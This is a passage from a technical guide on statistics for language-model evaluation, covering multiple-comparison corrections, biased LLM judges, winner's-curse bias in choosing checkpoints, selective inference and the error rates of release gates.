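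The argument is an instance of a general principle for stepwise procedures, which Goeman and Solari (2010) prove in *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control*. Each step only has to limit errors in the case where the team has rejected every false null and no true one, provided the thresholds never become stricter as the team rejects more nulls.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate (FDR), rejects every null up to the largest p-value that meets its threshold. Here that is the fifth, 0.040, so the procedure rejects five nulls. The threshold is based on an estimate of the share of rejections that are false. Six true nulls would produce an average of $6 \times 0.040 = 0.24$ p-values of 0.040 or less. There are five such p-values, so the estimated share is $0.24/5$, or 4.8%. Rejecting all six nulls would raise it to $6 \times 0.200/6$, or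 20%.

The usual proof of this procedure requires independent tests or the kind of positive dependence that arises when tests share a calibration set. It is unclear whether the proof covers pairwise comparisons, since their correlations can be positive or negative. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (2001) controls the FDR under any dependence by dividing each threshold by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, which is 2.45 for six tests. It rejects nothing in this example. Its first threshold is stricter than Bonferroni's, and it becomes more lenient only when many p-values are small. Since the FDR never exceeds the FWER, Holm's procedure also controls the FDR under any dependence, and it has more power in this example.

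These procedures find between zero and five differences on the same data, so the measurement policy has to specify one procedure before the results come in.

### Closed testing

Holm's procedure is a special case of closed testing, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel introduced in 1976. This method tests each null and, for every set of nulls, the combined hypothesis that all of them are true. A team rejects a null only if tests at the full 5% level reject both that null and every combined hypothesis that includes it. The hypothesis combining all the true nulls is itself true, so the team rejects it at most 5% of the time. Rejecting any true null requires rejecting that hypothesis too, so the chance of any false rejection is also at most 5%.

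Holm's procedure results from testing each combination of $s$ nulls by Bonferroni, which rejects the combination if its smallest p-value is at most $5\%/s$. The null with p-value 0.004 belongs to combinations of up to six nulls, and the team can reject all of them because 0.004 is below $5\%/6$. The null with p-value 0.011 belongs to the combination of the five nulls other than the one with p-value 0.004. The smallest p-value in this combination is 0.011, which is above $5\%/5$, so the team has to stop, as in Holm's procedure. Six nulls have 63 combinations and 36 nulls have about 69 billion, but Holm's thresholds give the same answer for 36 nulls in at most 36 steps.

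Holm's procedure does not use the fact that if models A and B are equal and B and C are equal, then A and C are equal. Because of this fact, four models have only 14 distinct combined hypotheses, including the six single pairs. If one pair differs, at most three of the other five can be equal, which happens when one model differs from three equal ones. Juliet Shaffer's 1986 procedure uses this limit, and Goeman and Solari fit the procedure into their general principle. After the first rejection, its threshold for the next three p-values is $5\%/3$, while Holm's starts at $5\%/5$. On the six p-values above, Shaffer's procedure rejects three nulls, two more than Holm's, and still limits the FWER under any dependence between the p-values.

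Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing the combined hypothesis that all the models are equal with a repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the variation between the models' averages with the variation left after removing each question's difficulty. If the ANOVA rejects that hypothesis, the team compares pairs of models with a correction for multiple comparisons. When every model answered every question and the questions are independent, he recommends Tukey's test, which uses the distribution of the gap between the highest and lowest averages. For clustered questions or missing answers, he recommends the Holm or Bonferroni correction if the team needs an exact guarantee. With pass/fail scores, he also advises checking the ANOVA against the Friedman test, which uses ranks.

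In his simulation of four equal models, the ANOVA rejected 5.2% of the time and Bonferroni produced a false claim 4.2% of the time. But the ANOVA limits false claims only when all the models are equal, which is called weak control. Strong control means the limit holds whichever nulls are true. If three models are equal and a fourth is far worse, the ANOVA will almost always reject, and uncorrected tests among the three equal models will then produce a false claim 12% of the time. The correction in the second stage prevents this. Holm's procedure would give the same guarantee without the ANOVA, which can only remove claims that the second stage would have produced.

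Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models and found that five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after Bonferroni or Holm correction. All five would have remained significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. When he analysed the same data with a mixed-effects model, one of the three pairs, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, was no longer significant under Bonferroni, because its p-value of 0.0034 was just above the cut-off of 0.0033. It was still significant under Tukey's adjustment, which gave a p-value of 0.040.

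### Shuffling the model labels

Tukey's test assumes normal errors. The Westfall–Young permutation test (1993) instead uses the observed scores to find how large the biggest difference would be by chance.

1. Put the scores in a table with a row for each question and a column for each model.
2. For each pair of models, divide the difference between their averages by its standard error and ignore the sign.
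3. Within each row, shuffle the scores among the models at random. Recalculate the statistics for all pairs and record the largest. Repeat this $B$ times.
4. For a pair with observed statistic $t$, calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles whose largest statistic is at least } t}{B+1},$$

and claim a difference if $p \le \alpha$.

This is the formula from the memorisation test, with shuffled tables in place of control passages. Suppose the models are interchangeable on every question. Given the set of scores in each row, every way of assigning them to the models was then equally likely, and the real table is just one more shuffle. The chance that its largest statistic leads to a claim is at most 5%. This limit is conditional on the scores in the table without the model names, and so it also holds on average over tables. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) describes permutation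 tests in these terms, as tests that condition on the sorted values of the data. For two models and pass/fail scores, shuffling changes only the rows where the models disagree, and the test becomes a two-sided exact McNemar test, apart from the randomness of the shuffles. (If questions come in groups, the team should apply the same shuffle to every question in a group.)

Taking the largest statistic accounts for the dependence between pairs without needing a formula for it. The resulting threshold is slightly lower than Bonferroni's. With four equally variable models, a difference has to exceed about 2.57 standard errors, compared with 2.64 under Bonferroni. With nine models, the thresholds are 3.10 and 3.20.

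The team should draw its shuffles at random from all possible ones. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) discusses a variant for treatment trials that allows only "balanced" shuffles, in which half of the shuffled treatment group comes from each original group. The error rate of this variant can be well above the nominal level, especially when that level is strict.

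The test also needs exchangeability, which means that relabelling the models would not change the joint distribution of their scores. Models with the same average score may not be exchangeable. For example, one model might always get a rating of 3 while another gets 1 half the time and 5 the other half. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) warns that the argument for an exact error rate fails when the distributions differ.

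Exchangeability across all models also fails when only some of them are equal. Suppose two weak models each pass a random half of the questions, independently of each other, and 18 strong models pass everything. Shuffling scores across models mostly replaces the weak models' scores with passes from strong ones, so two shuffled columns differ much less than the weak models' original columns do. If the team compares raw differences in pass rates, a nominal 5% test wrongly finds a difference between the two weak models about 12% of the time. Dividing the differences by their standard errors removes the excess false positives when there are many questions, but the guarantee is then only approximate.

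The Westfall–Young test therefore has weak control in general. It has strong control under a condition called subset pivotality, which *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction* defines in terms of the p-values. For any set of true nulls, the joint distribution of their p-values must be the same as it would be if the other nulls were true. This condition is sufficient for strong control but not necessary.

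A safer approach is to shuffle only the scores of the two models in each comparison, then apply Holm's or Shaffer's procedure to the resulting p-values. Each p-value is valid if the two models are exchangeable. This approach may also improve power, because *A permutation approach for ranking of multivariate populations* (2013) notes that shuffling among all groups can lose power when most pairs differ. Closed testing also works if the team tests each combined hypothesis by shuffling only among models that the hypothesis treats as equal.

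### Small samples and judge scores

Arawjo compared these corrections in simulations with 3 to 20 models and 15 to 1,000 items. The table shows how often each correction led to at least one false claim when all models were equal, and how often it distinguished the best model from every other model when the models differed.

| Procedure | False claims, pass/fail | Best model separated, pass/fail | False claims, continuous | Best model separated, continuous |
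|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

Romano–Wolf is a stepwise method that also uses the largest statistic and recalculates its cut-off after each round of rejections. Arawjo's package evalstats uses it by default for 30 or more items. For fewer items, or when any model has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures, he recommends Shaffer's procedure. On real pass/fail data with ten items, Romano–Wolf produced false claims 7.8% of the time. Shaffer's procedure seems the better default for a release gate at any sample size, since it matches the power of the resampling methods in these simulations and needs only valid p-values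 for the pairs.

The low rates of false claims in the Benjamini–Hochberg row apply only when all models are equal. In that case the FDR equals the FWER, so the procedure limits both. The Westfall–Young average includes a higher rate, 6.9%, on pass/fail data with 50 items. The exact test can't exceed 5% when all models are exchangeable, so the excess must come from a shortcut in the implementation or from simulated models that were not fully exchangeable.

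With few items, a valid correction often leaves almost no differences that can be established. Arawjo tested eight prompts for a small model on 120 support tickets, then repeatedly drew samples of 20 tickets to simulate a small evaluation. In 43% of draws, the highest-scoring prompt was not the best one. Even with bootstrap confidence intervals corrected for the 28 pairs of prompts, at least one interval missed the true difference in about 90% of draws. The default intervals in evalstats reduced this to 0.6%, but they ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws, compared with 97% when each draw had 80 tickets.

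A correction for multiple tests doesn't fix a biased judge. Arawjo shows this with 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters found no significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.47). A panel of six language model judges agreed well with human ratings (weighted kappa = 0.66, conventionally called "substantial agreement"). Yet the judges' scores differed significantly for three of the six pairs of topics, even after Holm's correction (smallest p = 0.0003). The judges had rated one topic too high and another too low, and with hundreds of essays even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

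Prediction-powered inference with 30 human-labelled essays per topic removed all the false differences. When Arawjo redrew the labelled essays 300 times, the corrected pairwise tests found a difference in 11 of the draws. A judge that agreed better with people would not necessarily have solved the problem. In his simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, uncorrected tests produced the most false claims when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a judge's bias is easier to detect when its random error is small.

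### The false share in one list

The choice between limiting the FWER and the FDR matters most when a few close comparisons are mixed with many obvious ones. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. It applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs, although it focused mainly on the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking. Three of those eight differences, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant. Only total scores were public, so the analysis had to treat the models as if they had answered separate questions. A paired test would probably find more of the differences significant.

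The three close gaps have uncorrected p-values between 0.017 and 0.029 by a normal approximation, and the other 33 are clearly significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the largest of 36 p-values is 5%, so all 36 differences are significant under that procedure. If the models in each of the three close pairs are actually equally good and the three tests are independent, the procedure produces at least one false claim about 13.5% of the time. Its FDR is only about 0.4%, because one false claim among 34 is a small share. Obvious differences in the list make the test of the doubtful ones more lenient, and a team could exploit this by adding a few very weak models to the comparison.

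Another limitation of the FDR is that it is an average over repetitions of the whole evaluation. A procedure whose list is entirely correct 90% of the time and half wrong 10% of the time has an FDR of 5%. If all the models are equal, a 5% FDR means that the list is usually empty and otherwise entirely false. The share of errors is more likely to vary widely between lists when the comparisons are dependent. For example, if many candidates are compared with one incumbent that was unlucky on these questions, they all look better than they are. From an FDR of 5%, a team can conclude only that the probability of half or more of the list being false is at most 10%.

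To control this risk directly, a team can limit the probability that the false share exceeds some value $\gamma$:

$$\Pr\!\left(\frac{V}{\max(R,1)} > \gamma\right) \le \alpha.$$

Statisticians call this controlling the false discovery exceedance. One method, which Mark van der Laan, Sandrine Dudoit and Katherine Pollard proposed in 2004, starts with the nulls that Holm's procedure rejects. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, none of these rejections is false. The team can then reject more nulls as long as these additions make up at most a share $\gamma$ of the final list, because even if every addition is false, the share of false rejections is still at most $\gamma$. In the nine-model case, Holm's procedure confirms 33 differences. With $\gamma = 10\%$, the team can add the other three and claim with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the 36 are false. For a list of fewer than ten, the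 same $\gamma$ allows no false entries, so the exceedance limit becomes a limit on the FWER.

This guarantee is also an average over repetitions, since no procedure can identify the bad lists. But it concerns how often a bad list occurs, which the FDR does not measure.

A release gate should limit the FWER, with Holm's or Shaffer's procedure, because a single false claim can put a bad model into use. The family of tests should include every comparison that could have led to a release, whether or not the team reports it. (Releasing whichever model ranks first creates a further problem, covered under testing a model after choosing it as the best.) *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates the effect of limiting the FWER for 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. A Bonferroni correction multiplies the number of questions needed to detect a given difference by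 about 2.1, and Holm's procedure needs at most that many. Among pairs whose scores differed by 2 to 5 points, the benchmark could not separate four out of ten without the correction and six out of ten with it.

The FDR suits a screening list, where a false entry leads only to one unnecessary evaluation. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% to all 36 pairs of nine recent models, with about 160 tasks per pair, and 34 of the differences remain significant. The other two are both between neighbours in the ranking, and three more differences between neighbours are only narrowly significant. All differences between models two or more ranks apart are clearly significant, so *APEX-Accounting* treats the order as reliable except between these neighbours. A team that wanted to release a model because of one of the three narrow differences should test that pair again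 on new tasks, because the FDR applies to the list as a whole and not to each difference in it.

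## Testing a model after choosing it as the best

A training run saves many checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive stages. A team that tests 20 of them will want to release the one with the highest score and use the same results to claim that it beats the incumbent. The null hypothesis for each checkpoint is that it is no better than the incumbent. If the team fixed the list in advance, correcting for 20 candidates limits the chance of a false release. But the correction doesn't remove the bias in the winner's score, and its error limit is an average over every checkpoint that could have won.

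### How far the best score overstates

Suppose each of the 20 checkpoints truly passes 80% of tasks, and the team tests each on a separate sample of 400 tasks. Each score then has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The highest of the 20 scores averages 83.7% under a normal approximation, although the checkpoint with that score is no better than the rest.

| Checkpoints tested | Average overstatement of the best score |
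|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

When checkpoints answer the same tasks, the errors in their scores are partly shared, and the shared part doesn't affect which checkpoint scores highest. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement for 20 checkpoints falls to 2.6 points.

Real differences between checkpoints also reduce it. For two checkpoints with independent errors of size $\sigma$ and a true gap of $\Delta$, the winner's score is too high by an average of

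$$\sqrt2\,\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. With $\sigma$ at 2 points, that is 1.1 points for a gap of half a point and almost nothing for a gap of ten. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) simulates leaderboards with gaps of these two sizes. It corrects the winner's score by drawing many samples of $N^{0.9}$ questions from a benchmark of $N$, or about 500 from a benchmark of 1,000.

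Confidence intervals have the same problem. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) computed ordinary 90% intervals for the winner's true value in simulated contests. When the candidates did not differ, the interval contained that value less than 1% of the time. When they differed strongly, it did so 88.8% of the time, because the best candidate nearly always won regardless of luck.

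The bias carries over when the winner becomes the next incumbent. Suppose its score is 3 points too high on these tasks, and the next winner's score on the same tasks is 4 points too high. The second measured gain is then only 1 point too large. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) uses this relation to study systems that repeatedly adopt improved versions of themselves, and measures the overstatement by comparing gains on the tasks used for selection with gains on held-out tasks. A better candidate may also lose to an incumbent whose score is inflated.

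### Correcting for a cut-off

Suppose the team keeps a checkpoint only if its z-score (the observed gain over the incumbent divided by the standard error) exceeds 1.645. Checkpoints with no true gain pass 5% of the time, and those that pass have an average z-score of 2.06. *Sampling models for selective inference* (García Rasines and Young, 2025) describes the same effect in published research. If several groups study an effect that doesn't exist and publish only their significant results, readers will conclude that it does.

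Conditional selective inference calculates the error probability among the results that survive selection. If a checkpoint has no true gain, its z-score $Z$ is standard normal, and for any $z$ above 1.645

$$\Pr(Z \ge z \mid Z > 1.645) = \frac{\Pr(Z \ge z)}{\Pr(Z > 1.645)} = \frac{p}{0.05}.$$

For $z = 2.5$, the ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.006, and the p-value conditional on passing the screen is 0.124. Among checkpoints with no real improvement that pass the screen, about one in eight would score at least this high.

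| Correction | p-value for $z = 2.5$ | z-score needed at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 1.64 |
| Bonferroni, 5 checkpoints | 0.031 | 2.33 |
| Bonferroni, 20 checkpoints | 0.124 | 2.81 |
| Conditional on passing 1.645 | 0.124 | 2.81 |

The last two rows agree only because multiplying by 20 is the same as dividing by 0.05. With 100 checkpoints, the Bonferroni p-value would be 0.62, while the conditional p-value would still be 0.124. If the team raised its cut-off to 2.0, the conditional p-value would rise to 0.273 and the Bonferroni values would not change.

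Bonferroni limits the chance of any false claim among all the tests, so it depends on how many tests there are. The conditional p-value concerns a single checkpoint, given that it passed. If the checkpoints' errors are independent, the number of other checkpoints doesn't affect how this one's score varies above the cut-off. But the team has to know the cut-off and to have applied it strictly. A team that would have kept a z-score of 1.2 if nothing better had turned up can't get a conditional p-value by dividing by 0.05.

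The conditional correction alone does not limit the number of false claims. Among 100 worthless checkpoints, about five pass the screen, and each of those has a 5% chance of producing a false claim. The chance of at least one false claim is 22%. To limit the familywise error rate, the team needs a further correction, such as comparing the conditional p-values of the $k$ checkpoints that pass with $5\%/k$.

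Dividing a p-value by 0.05 must also keep it valid when a checkpoint is worse than the incumbent. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) defines a class of p-values that stay valid under every selection rule once they are adjusted for that rule, and shows that p-values from one-sided tests of a normal mean belong to this class.

With small counts, the ordinary p-value has to be divided by the actual probability of passing the screen, not the nominal level. Suppose a checkpoint and the incumbent disagree on 12 tasks, and the screen is an exact McNemar test for improvement at the 0.05 level. The checkpoint passes if it wins ten or more of those tasks, which an equally good checkpoint does with probability 79/4096, or 1.9%. Eleven wins give an ordinary p-value of 13/4096, so the conditional p-value is 13/79, or 0.165. Dividing by 0.05 would give 0.063, which is far too small.

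For such cases, García Rasines and Young advise holding fixed in the correction whatever the screen held fixed. In their example, the sample size is random. A bad candidate passes a screen more easily on a small sample, so an analysis that averages over sample sizes would treat the sample size itself as evidence about quality. For the McNemar screen, their advice means holding the number of discordant pairs fixed.

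### Correcting for being the best of several

A team that simply takes the highest scorer has no fixed cut-off, but it can use the runner-up's score as one. Neufeld and colleagues condition on which candidate won and on the runner-up's score, $l$. If the scores are independent, the winner's score then follows a normal distribution with everything below $l$ removed. The conditional p-value is

$$\frac{\Pr(Z \ge z)}{\Pr(Z \ge l)},$$

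which is the winner's ordinary p-value divided by the runner-up's. The table shows the result for a winner with a z-score of 2.5, along with the 95% lower bound on its true gain in standard errors. Without a correction, that bound would be 0.9.

| Runner-up's z-score | Conditional p-value | Lower bound on true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.039 | 0.2 |
| 1.645 | 0.124 | −1.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.273 | −3.6 |
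| 2.4 | 0.757 | −27.5 |

If the standard error is 2 points, the last bound allows for a true loss of 55 points. When the top two scores are close, almost no information is left for the test, and Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that intervals of this kind can be infinitely wide on average. The result is hardest to accept when the top two checkpoints are both excellent. With z-scores of 4.0 and 3.9, the conditional p-value is 0.66, although either checkpoint would easily pass a Bonferroni correction for 20 checkpoints.

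*On selection and conditioning in multiple testing and selective inference* (Goeman and Solari, 2024) shows that using a stricter fixed cut-off instead would not give a conditional guarantee. A worthless checkpoint can beat an excellent one only if its p-value is even smaller than the excellent one's. So however strict the cut-off, a sufficiently good rival can bring the probability of error, given that the worthless checkpoint won, arbitrarily close to 100%.

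Independence is a poor assumption when every checkpoint's gain is measured against the same incumbent. If the z-scores have a correlation of ½, as they do when the only noise they share is the incumbent's, the right cut-off is $2l - z$. A winner at 2.5 and a runner-up at 2.0 then give a cut-off of 1.5 and a conditional p-value of 0.093, much lower than the 0.273 under independence. Some of the runner-up's high score comes from noise that both checkpoints share, so the two were less close than their scores suggest.

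### Holding back information for the test

A team can avoid these calculations by data splitting, which means dividing the tasks at random, choosing the checkpoint with one part, and testing it with the other. An ordinary test on the second part is then valid however the team used the first, even if it inspected results informally and changed its mind. The test is less precise because it uses fewer tasks. With half of the tasks, the standard error is about 1.4 times as large as with all of them.

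*PragReST* (2026), which trains language models to understand implied meaning, saves a checkpoint at every training step and picks the one with the highest accuracy on a freshly generated set of questions. It reports results on benchmarks that share no items with that set. The chosen checkpoint's accuracy on the selection set will tend to be too high, but the benchmark results are free of that bias.

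Data thinning does the same with a single number. Suppose the team has only one overall score $Y$ for each checkpoint, normally distributed around the true value $\mu$ with known variance $\sigma^2$. It chooses a share $\varepsilon$ of the information to spend on selection, draws random noise $\zeta$ with mean zero and variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\sigma^2$, and computes

$$Y_{\text{sel}} = \varepsilon Y + \zeta, \qquad Y_{\text{inf}} = Y - Y_{\text{sel}}.$$

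Both parts contain $Y$, which alone would make them correlated, but the noise enters them with opposite signs and exactly cancels this correlation, so the parts are independent. The team picks the checkpoint with the highest $Y_{\text{sel}}$ and tests it on $Y_{\text{inf}}$, whose mean is $(1-\varepsilon)\mu$.

Thinning relies on assumptions that splitting doesn't need. The variance must be known, and if the checkpoints answered the same tasks, the added noise must have the same correlations as the scores. Neufeld and colleagues thinned gene counts from blood cells that were supposed to be all of one type, and the p-values were still too small, probably because the counts did not follow the assumed distributions. The choice of checkpoint also depends on the random noise, so a team could redraw it until its favourite won. The measurement policy should therefore fix the seed.

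Splitting has its own weakness: if a team searches one half of the data and finds a narrow group of tasks on which a model does badly, the other half may contain few or none of those tasks. This happened in simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, in which an algorithm searched 200 observations for subgroups and some of the resulting intervals were infinitely wide. Thinning gave finite intervals because it divides every observation.

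Splitting and thinning use the selection data only to make the choice and discard the rest of the information in it. Data carving recovers this information by selecting on part of the data and testing on all of it, conditional on the selection. Another method selects on noisy scores and then tests on the original ones. Suppose the team adds noise as large as the standard error to each z-score before applying the 1.645 screen. For a checkpoint with an original z-score of 2.5, the conditional p-value falls from 0.124 to 0.044. But this checkpoint now has a 20% chance of failing the screen, and a worthless one passes it 12% of the time instead of 5%. The team also has to derive a new formula for each selection rule, whereas it can use standard software after splitting or thinning.

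The loss of power depends on how many checkpoints are truly better than the incumbent. The table gives the chance of certifying such a checkpoint when the team tests 20 checkpoints with independent errors and each better one has a true gain of three standard errors.

| Method, at the 5% level | One of 20 is better | Five of 20 are better |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni on all the data | 57% | 99% |
| Conditional on winning | 52% | 36% |
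| Splitting or thinning in half | 41% | 66% |

When five checkpoints are good, the runner-up is usually good as well, and the conditional test loses power for that reason.

### The dispute over conditioning on selection

Neufeld and colleagues accept such drawbacks because they think a guarantee should hold for the candidate actually chosen. In one simulation, the best candidate had a true value of four standard errors and all the others had zero. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals for the winner contained its true value 98.3% of the time. This rate was 100% when the best candidate won, but 81.1% when another candidate won, which happened in about 9% of contests. They give the example of a government that adopts whichever programme did best in a trial. If it uses the Bonferroni interval, it is most likely to be overconfident when it has adopted the wrong programme.

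Goeman and Solari treat selection and the correction that follows as one method, because the same team chooses both, and they judge that method by what it finally rejects. The team starts with the set $U$ of all hypotheses it could have tested, selects a subset $S$, and rejects a subset $R$ of $S$. A conditional guarantee implies the unconditional one, so every conditional method is also an unconditional method on $U$. For every conditional method, there is therefore an unconditional one that rejects at least as much. Goeman and Solari call this result trivial, but it leaves open the interesting question of how often a team can reject strictly more by giving up the conditional guarantee.

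Goeman and Solari's simplest example has two independent p-values and a screen that keeps those at or below some value. With a screen at 0.20 and a false discovery rate (FDR) limit of 5%, if both checkpoints are worthless, at least one passes the screen with probability $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%, and the overall rate of false claims is $36\% \times 5\% = 1.8\%$. The other 3.2 percentage points go unused because a conditional method can't use the error allowance from occasions when the screen keeps nothing. Goeman and Solari raise the level after screening to $5\%/0.36$, or 13.9%, and relax the test of the second checkpoint once the first has passed.

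| Situation | p-value needed, conditional | p-value needed, unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint passes the screen | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Both pass: the smaller p-value | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Both pass: the larger, once the smaller has succeeded | 0.020 | 0.100 |

If both checkpoints pass the screen, the team can also certify both when neither p-value exceeds the value in the top row. The unconditional procedure certifies everything the conditional one does and sometimes more, and its FDR is still at most 5%. But if both checkpoints are worthless and one passes the screen, the chance of a false claim under this procedure is 13.9%. The 5% is an average of 13.9% when at least one checkpoint passes the screen and zero when neither does.

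Goeman and Solari also improve the procedure while keeping the conditional guarantee, by letting it certify checkpoints that failed the screen. When the screen keeps nothing, this version certifies a checkpoint with a p-value between 0.20 and 0.22. They call it "quite a strange one", and no release team would use it. It illustrates their general explanation for the loss of power, which is that a conditional guarantee forces a method to spread its error allowance over every possible selection, and some of that allowance can't be used if the method may not certify discarded checkpoints.

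They also simulated choosing a single winner from 100 hypotheses, of which up to ten were false. The conditional test, which divides the winner's p-value by the runner-up's, lost power as more hypotheses were false. An unconditional test of the winner alone, which rejects when its p-value is at most $1 - 0.95^{1/100}$, did better in every scenario. However, the conditional test can reject in some cases where the unconditional one does not. If the other 99 hypotheses all have p-values of 1, the conditional test rejects when the winner's p-value is at most 0.05, while the unconditional test still requires about 0.0005 or less.

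Goeman and Solari prove that a strict improvement exists under any of several conditions:

- The selection step sometimes selects nothing.
- The selection contains no true null hypothesis with at least some known probability, and the method doesn't always reject everything it selects.
- The true state that makes errors most likely depends on what the team selected, so no single state uses up the full 5% every time. Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, the preprint of the same article, give a case where the level of each test can rise from 5% to 6.54%.
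- The method limits the familywise error rate and sometimes rejects everything it selected while other hypotheses remain. It can then go on to test those.

Data splitting meets the last of these conditions. A team could rank all its checkpoints on the selection half and then use fixed-order testing on the other half, starting with the top-ranked one. This can certify more checkpoints but doesn't make the top one more likely to pass, so it helps little if the team needs only one. Some of the other improvements are artificial. In one of the preprint's proofs, when the selection is empty, the improved method draws a random number and, with 5% probability, rejects every hypothesis.

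Suppose a team tests 20 checkpoints on half of its data, keeps those with p-values of at most 0.20, and tests them again on the other half with a Bonferroni correction. If it keeps eight, the conditional correction requires $p \le 0.05/8 \approx 0.006$. The unconditional correction requires $p \le 0.05/(20 \times 0.20) = 0.0125$ however many the team keeps, so it is more lenient when the team keeps more than four, which is likely if many of the checkpoints are good.

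Neufeld and colleagues do not answer Goeman and Solari directly, but their case for conditioning doesn't depend on power. A method that makes more correct claims on average can still be unreliable when the wrong candidate wins. García Rasines and Young make a similar point about reported results. If a team repeats its procedure but reports a confidence interval only when it selects something, a conditional 95% guarantee means that at least 95% of the reported intervals are correct. Under an unconditional guarantee, occasions with no report can count as successes. Goeman and Solari reply that unconditional measures such as the familywise error rate are good enough, since critics seldom call them too lenient.

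Supporters and critics of conditioning also disagree about whether it should discard the information in a selection. Supporters trace conditioning to R. A. Fisher, who conditioned on quantities that carry little or no information about the question, such as the total number of passes in his exact test. Goeman and Solari find this precedent hard to accept for selection, because a selection usually reflects real evidence. A checkpoint that won probably won partly because it is good, and a conditional test discards that evidence. García Rasines and Young concede that the selection is informative but would still condition on it, because it happened before the team settled on its question.

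Each side accepts that the other's approach can be reasonable in some cases. Neufeld and colleagues allow that requiring conditional coverage can leave almost no power, and that an unconditional guarantee may then be more realistic. Goeman and Solari accept selection-adjusted p-values without a further correction if the analyst did not control the selection and an uncorrected test would have been suitable for a fixed list. An outside auditor might be in this position. If a developer submits one checkpoint and can show that it submits only checkpoints with z-scores above 1.645, the auditor can apply the conditional correction without knowing how many others the developer tried.

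A team with its own fixed list of checkpoints would usually do better to use all of the data and correct for the whole list with Holm's procedure or closed testing. If most of the checkpoints were never close to being chosen, *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) offers a less severe correction, which covers only the selections that look plausible in hindsight. This method requires the team to specify its selection rule in advance, and neither it nor the conditional method is always better. If nobody can state the selection rule, because people chose by looking at the results and arguing over them, the team needs to hold back some tasks or collect new ones. A team also needs held-back or new tasks to get an unbiased estimate of how good the released checkpoint is.

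## How many of the released models are bad

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 candidates in a pool are bad, meaning they violate the stated requirement. A gate that releases 5% of the bad candidates and 60% of the good ones will release 45 bad candidates and 60 good ones. About 43% of the released candidates are then bad, even though the gate meets its 5% limit on false releases.

Bayes' rule gives this share in general. If a share $\pi_0$ of the pool is bad, and the gate releases a bad candidate with probability $q$ and a good one with probability $s$, then

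$$\Pr(\text{bad} \mid \text{released}) = \frac{\pi_0\,q}{\pi_0\,q + (1-\pi_0)\,s}.$$

A limit on the Type I error caps $q$ but does not restrict $\pi_0$ or the power $s$. The table shows the share of released models that are bad when $q$ is exactly 5%.

| Bad candidates in the pool | 20% of good ones pass | 60% pass | 95% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 20% | 7.7% | 5.0% |
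| 90% | 69% | 43% | 32% |
| 99% | 96% | 89% | 84% |

A gate that released 5% of candidates at random would also meet the 5% limit, but on average its releases would contain the same share of bad models as the pool. Lowering the limit doesn't guarantee a smaller share, because a stricter gate usually passes fewer good candidates too.

A team may know neither $\pi_0$ nor $s$, but it can count how many candidates the gate releases. Bad releases make up at most 5% of all candidates, so the bad share of releases is at most 5% divided by the overall release rate. The gate above releases 10.5% of candidates, which gives a bound of 48%. The bound is 10% for a gate that releases half of its candidates, but if a gate releases only 5%, every model it releases could be bad.

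Weak gates release many bad candidates even from a favourable pool. The gate in *AGO AI Quality Gate* had a simulated false-release rate of 22% to 35%. If half the candidates in a pool had got worse and the gate passed all the rest, 18% to 26% of its releases would be bad.

### A gate made of correlated tests

Many gates run a suite of tests and require a candidate to pass all of them. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how many of $k$ tests a gate should require a candidate to pass, given a target share of good models among the releases. The main calculations assume that a bad candidate passes any one test 30% of the time, a good candidate fails it 5% of the time, and the pool has 100 bad candidates for every good one.

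If the tests were independent, a bad candidate would pass eight of them with probability $0.3^8$, or less than 0.01%. But a flaw that one test misses is likely to get past similar tests too. Pollanen represents this with a hidden score for candidate $i$ on test $j$,

$$S_{ij} = \sqrt{\rho}\,\theta_i + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\theta_i$ and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ are independent standard normal variables. The candidate passes the test if its score exceeds a cut-off $c$, set separately for good and bad candidates so that they pass at the stated rates. The factor $\theta_i$ is the same for every test. For a bad candidate, it measures how well the flaw hides from the whole suite. The correlation between scores on two tests, among candidates that are all good or all bad, is $\rho$.

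For a given $\theta$, the tests are independent and the candidate passes each with probability

$$g(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\rho}\,\theta - c}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right),$$

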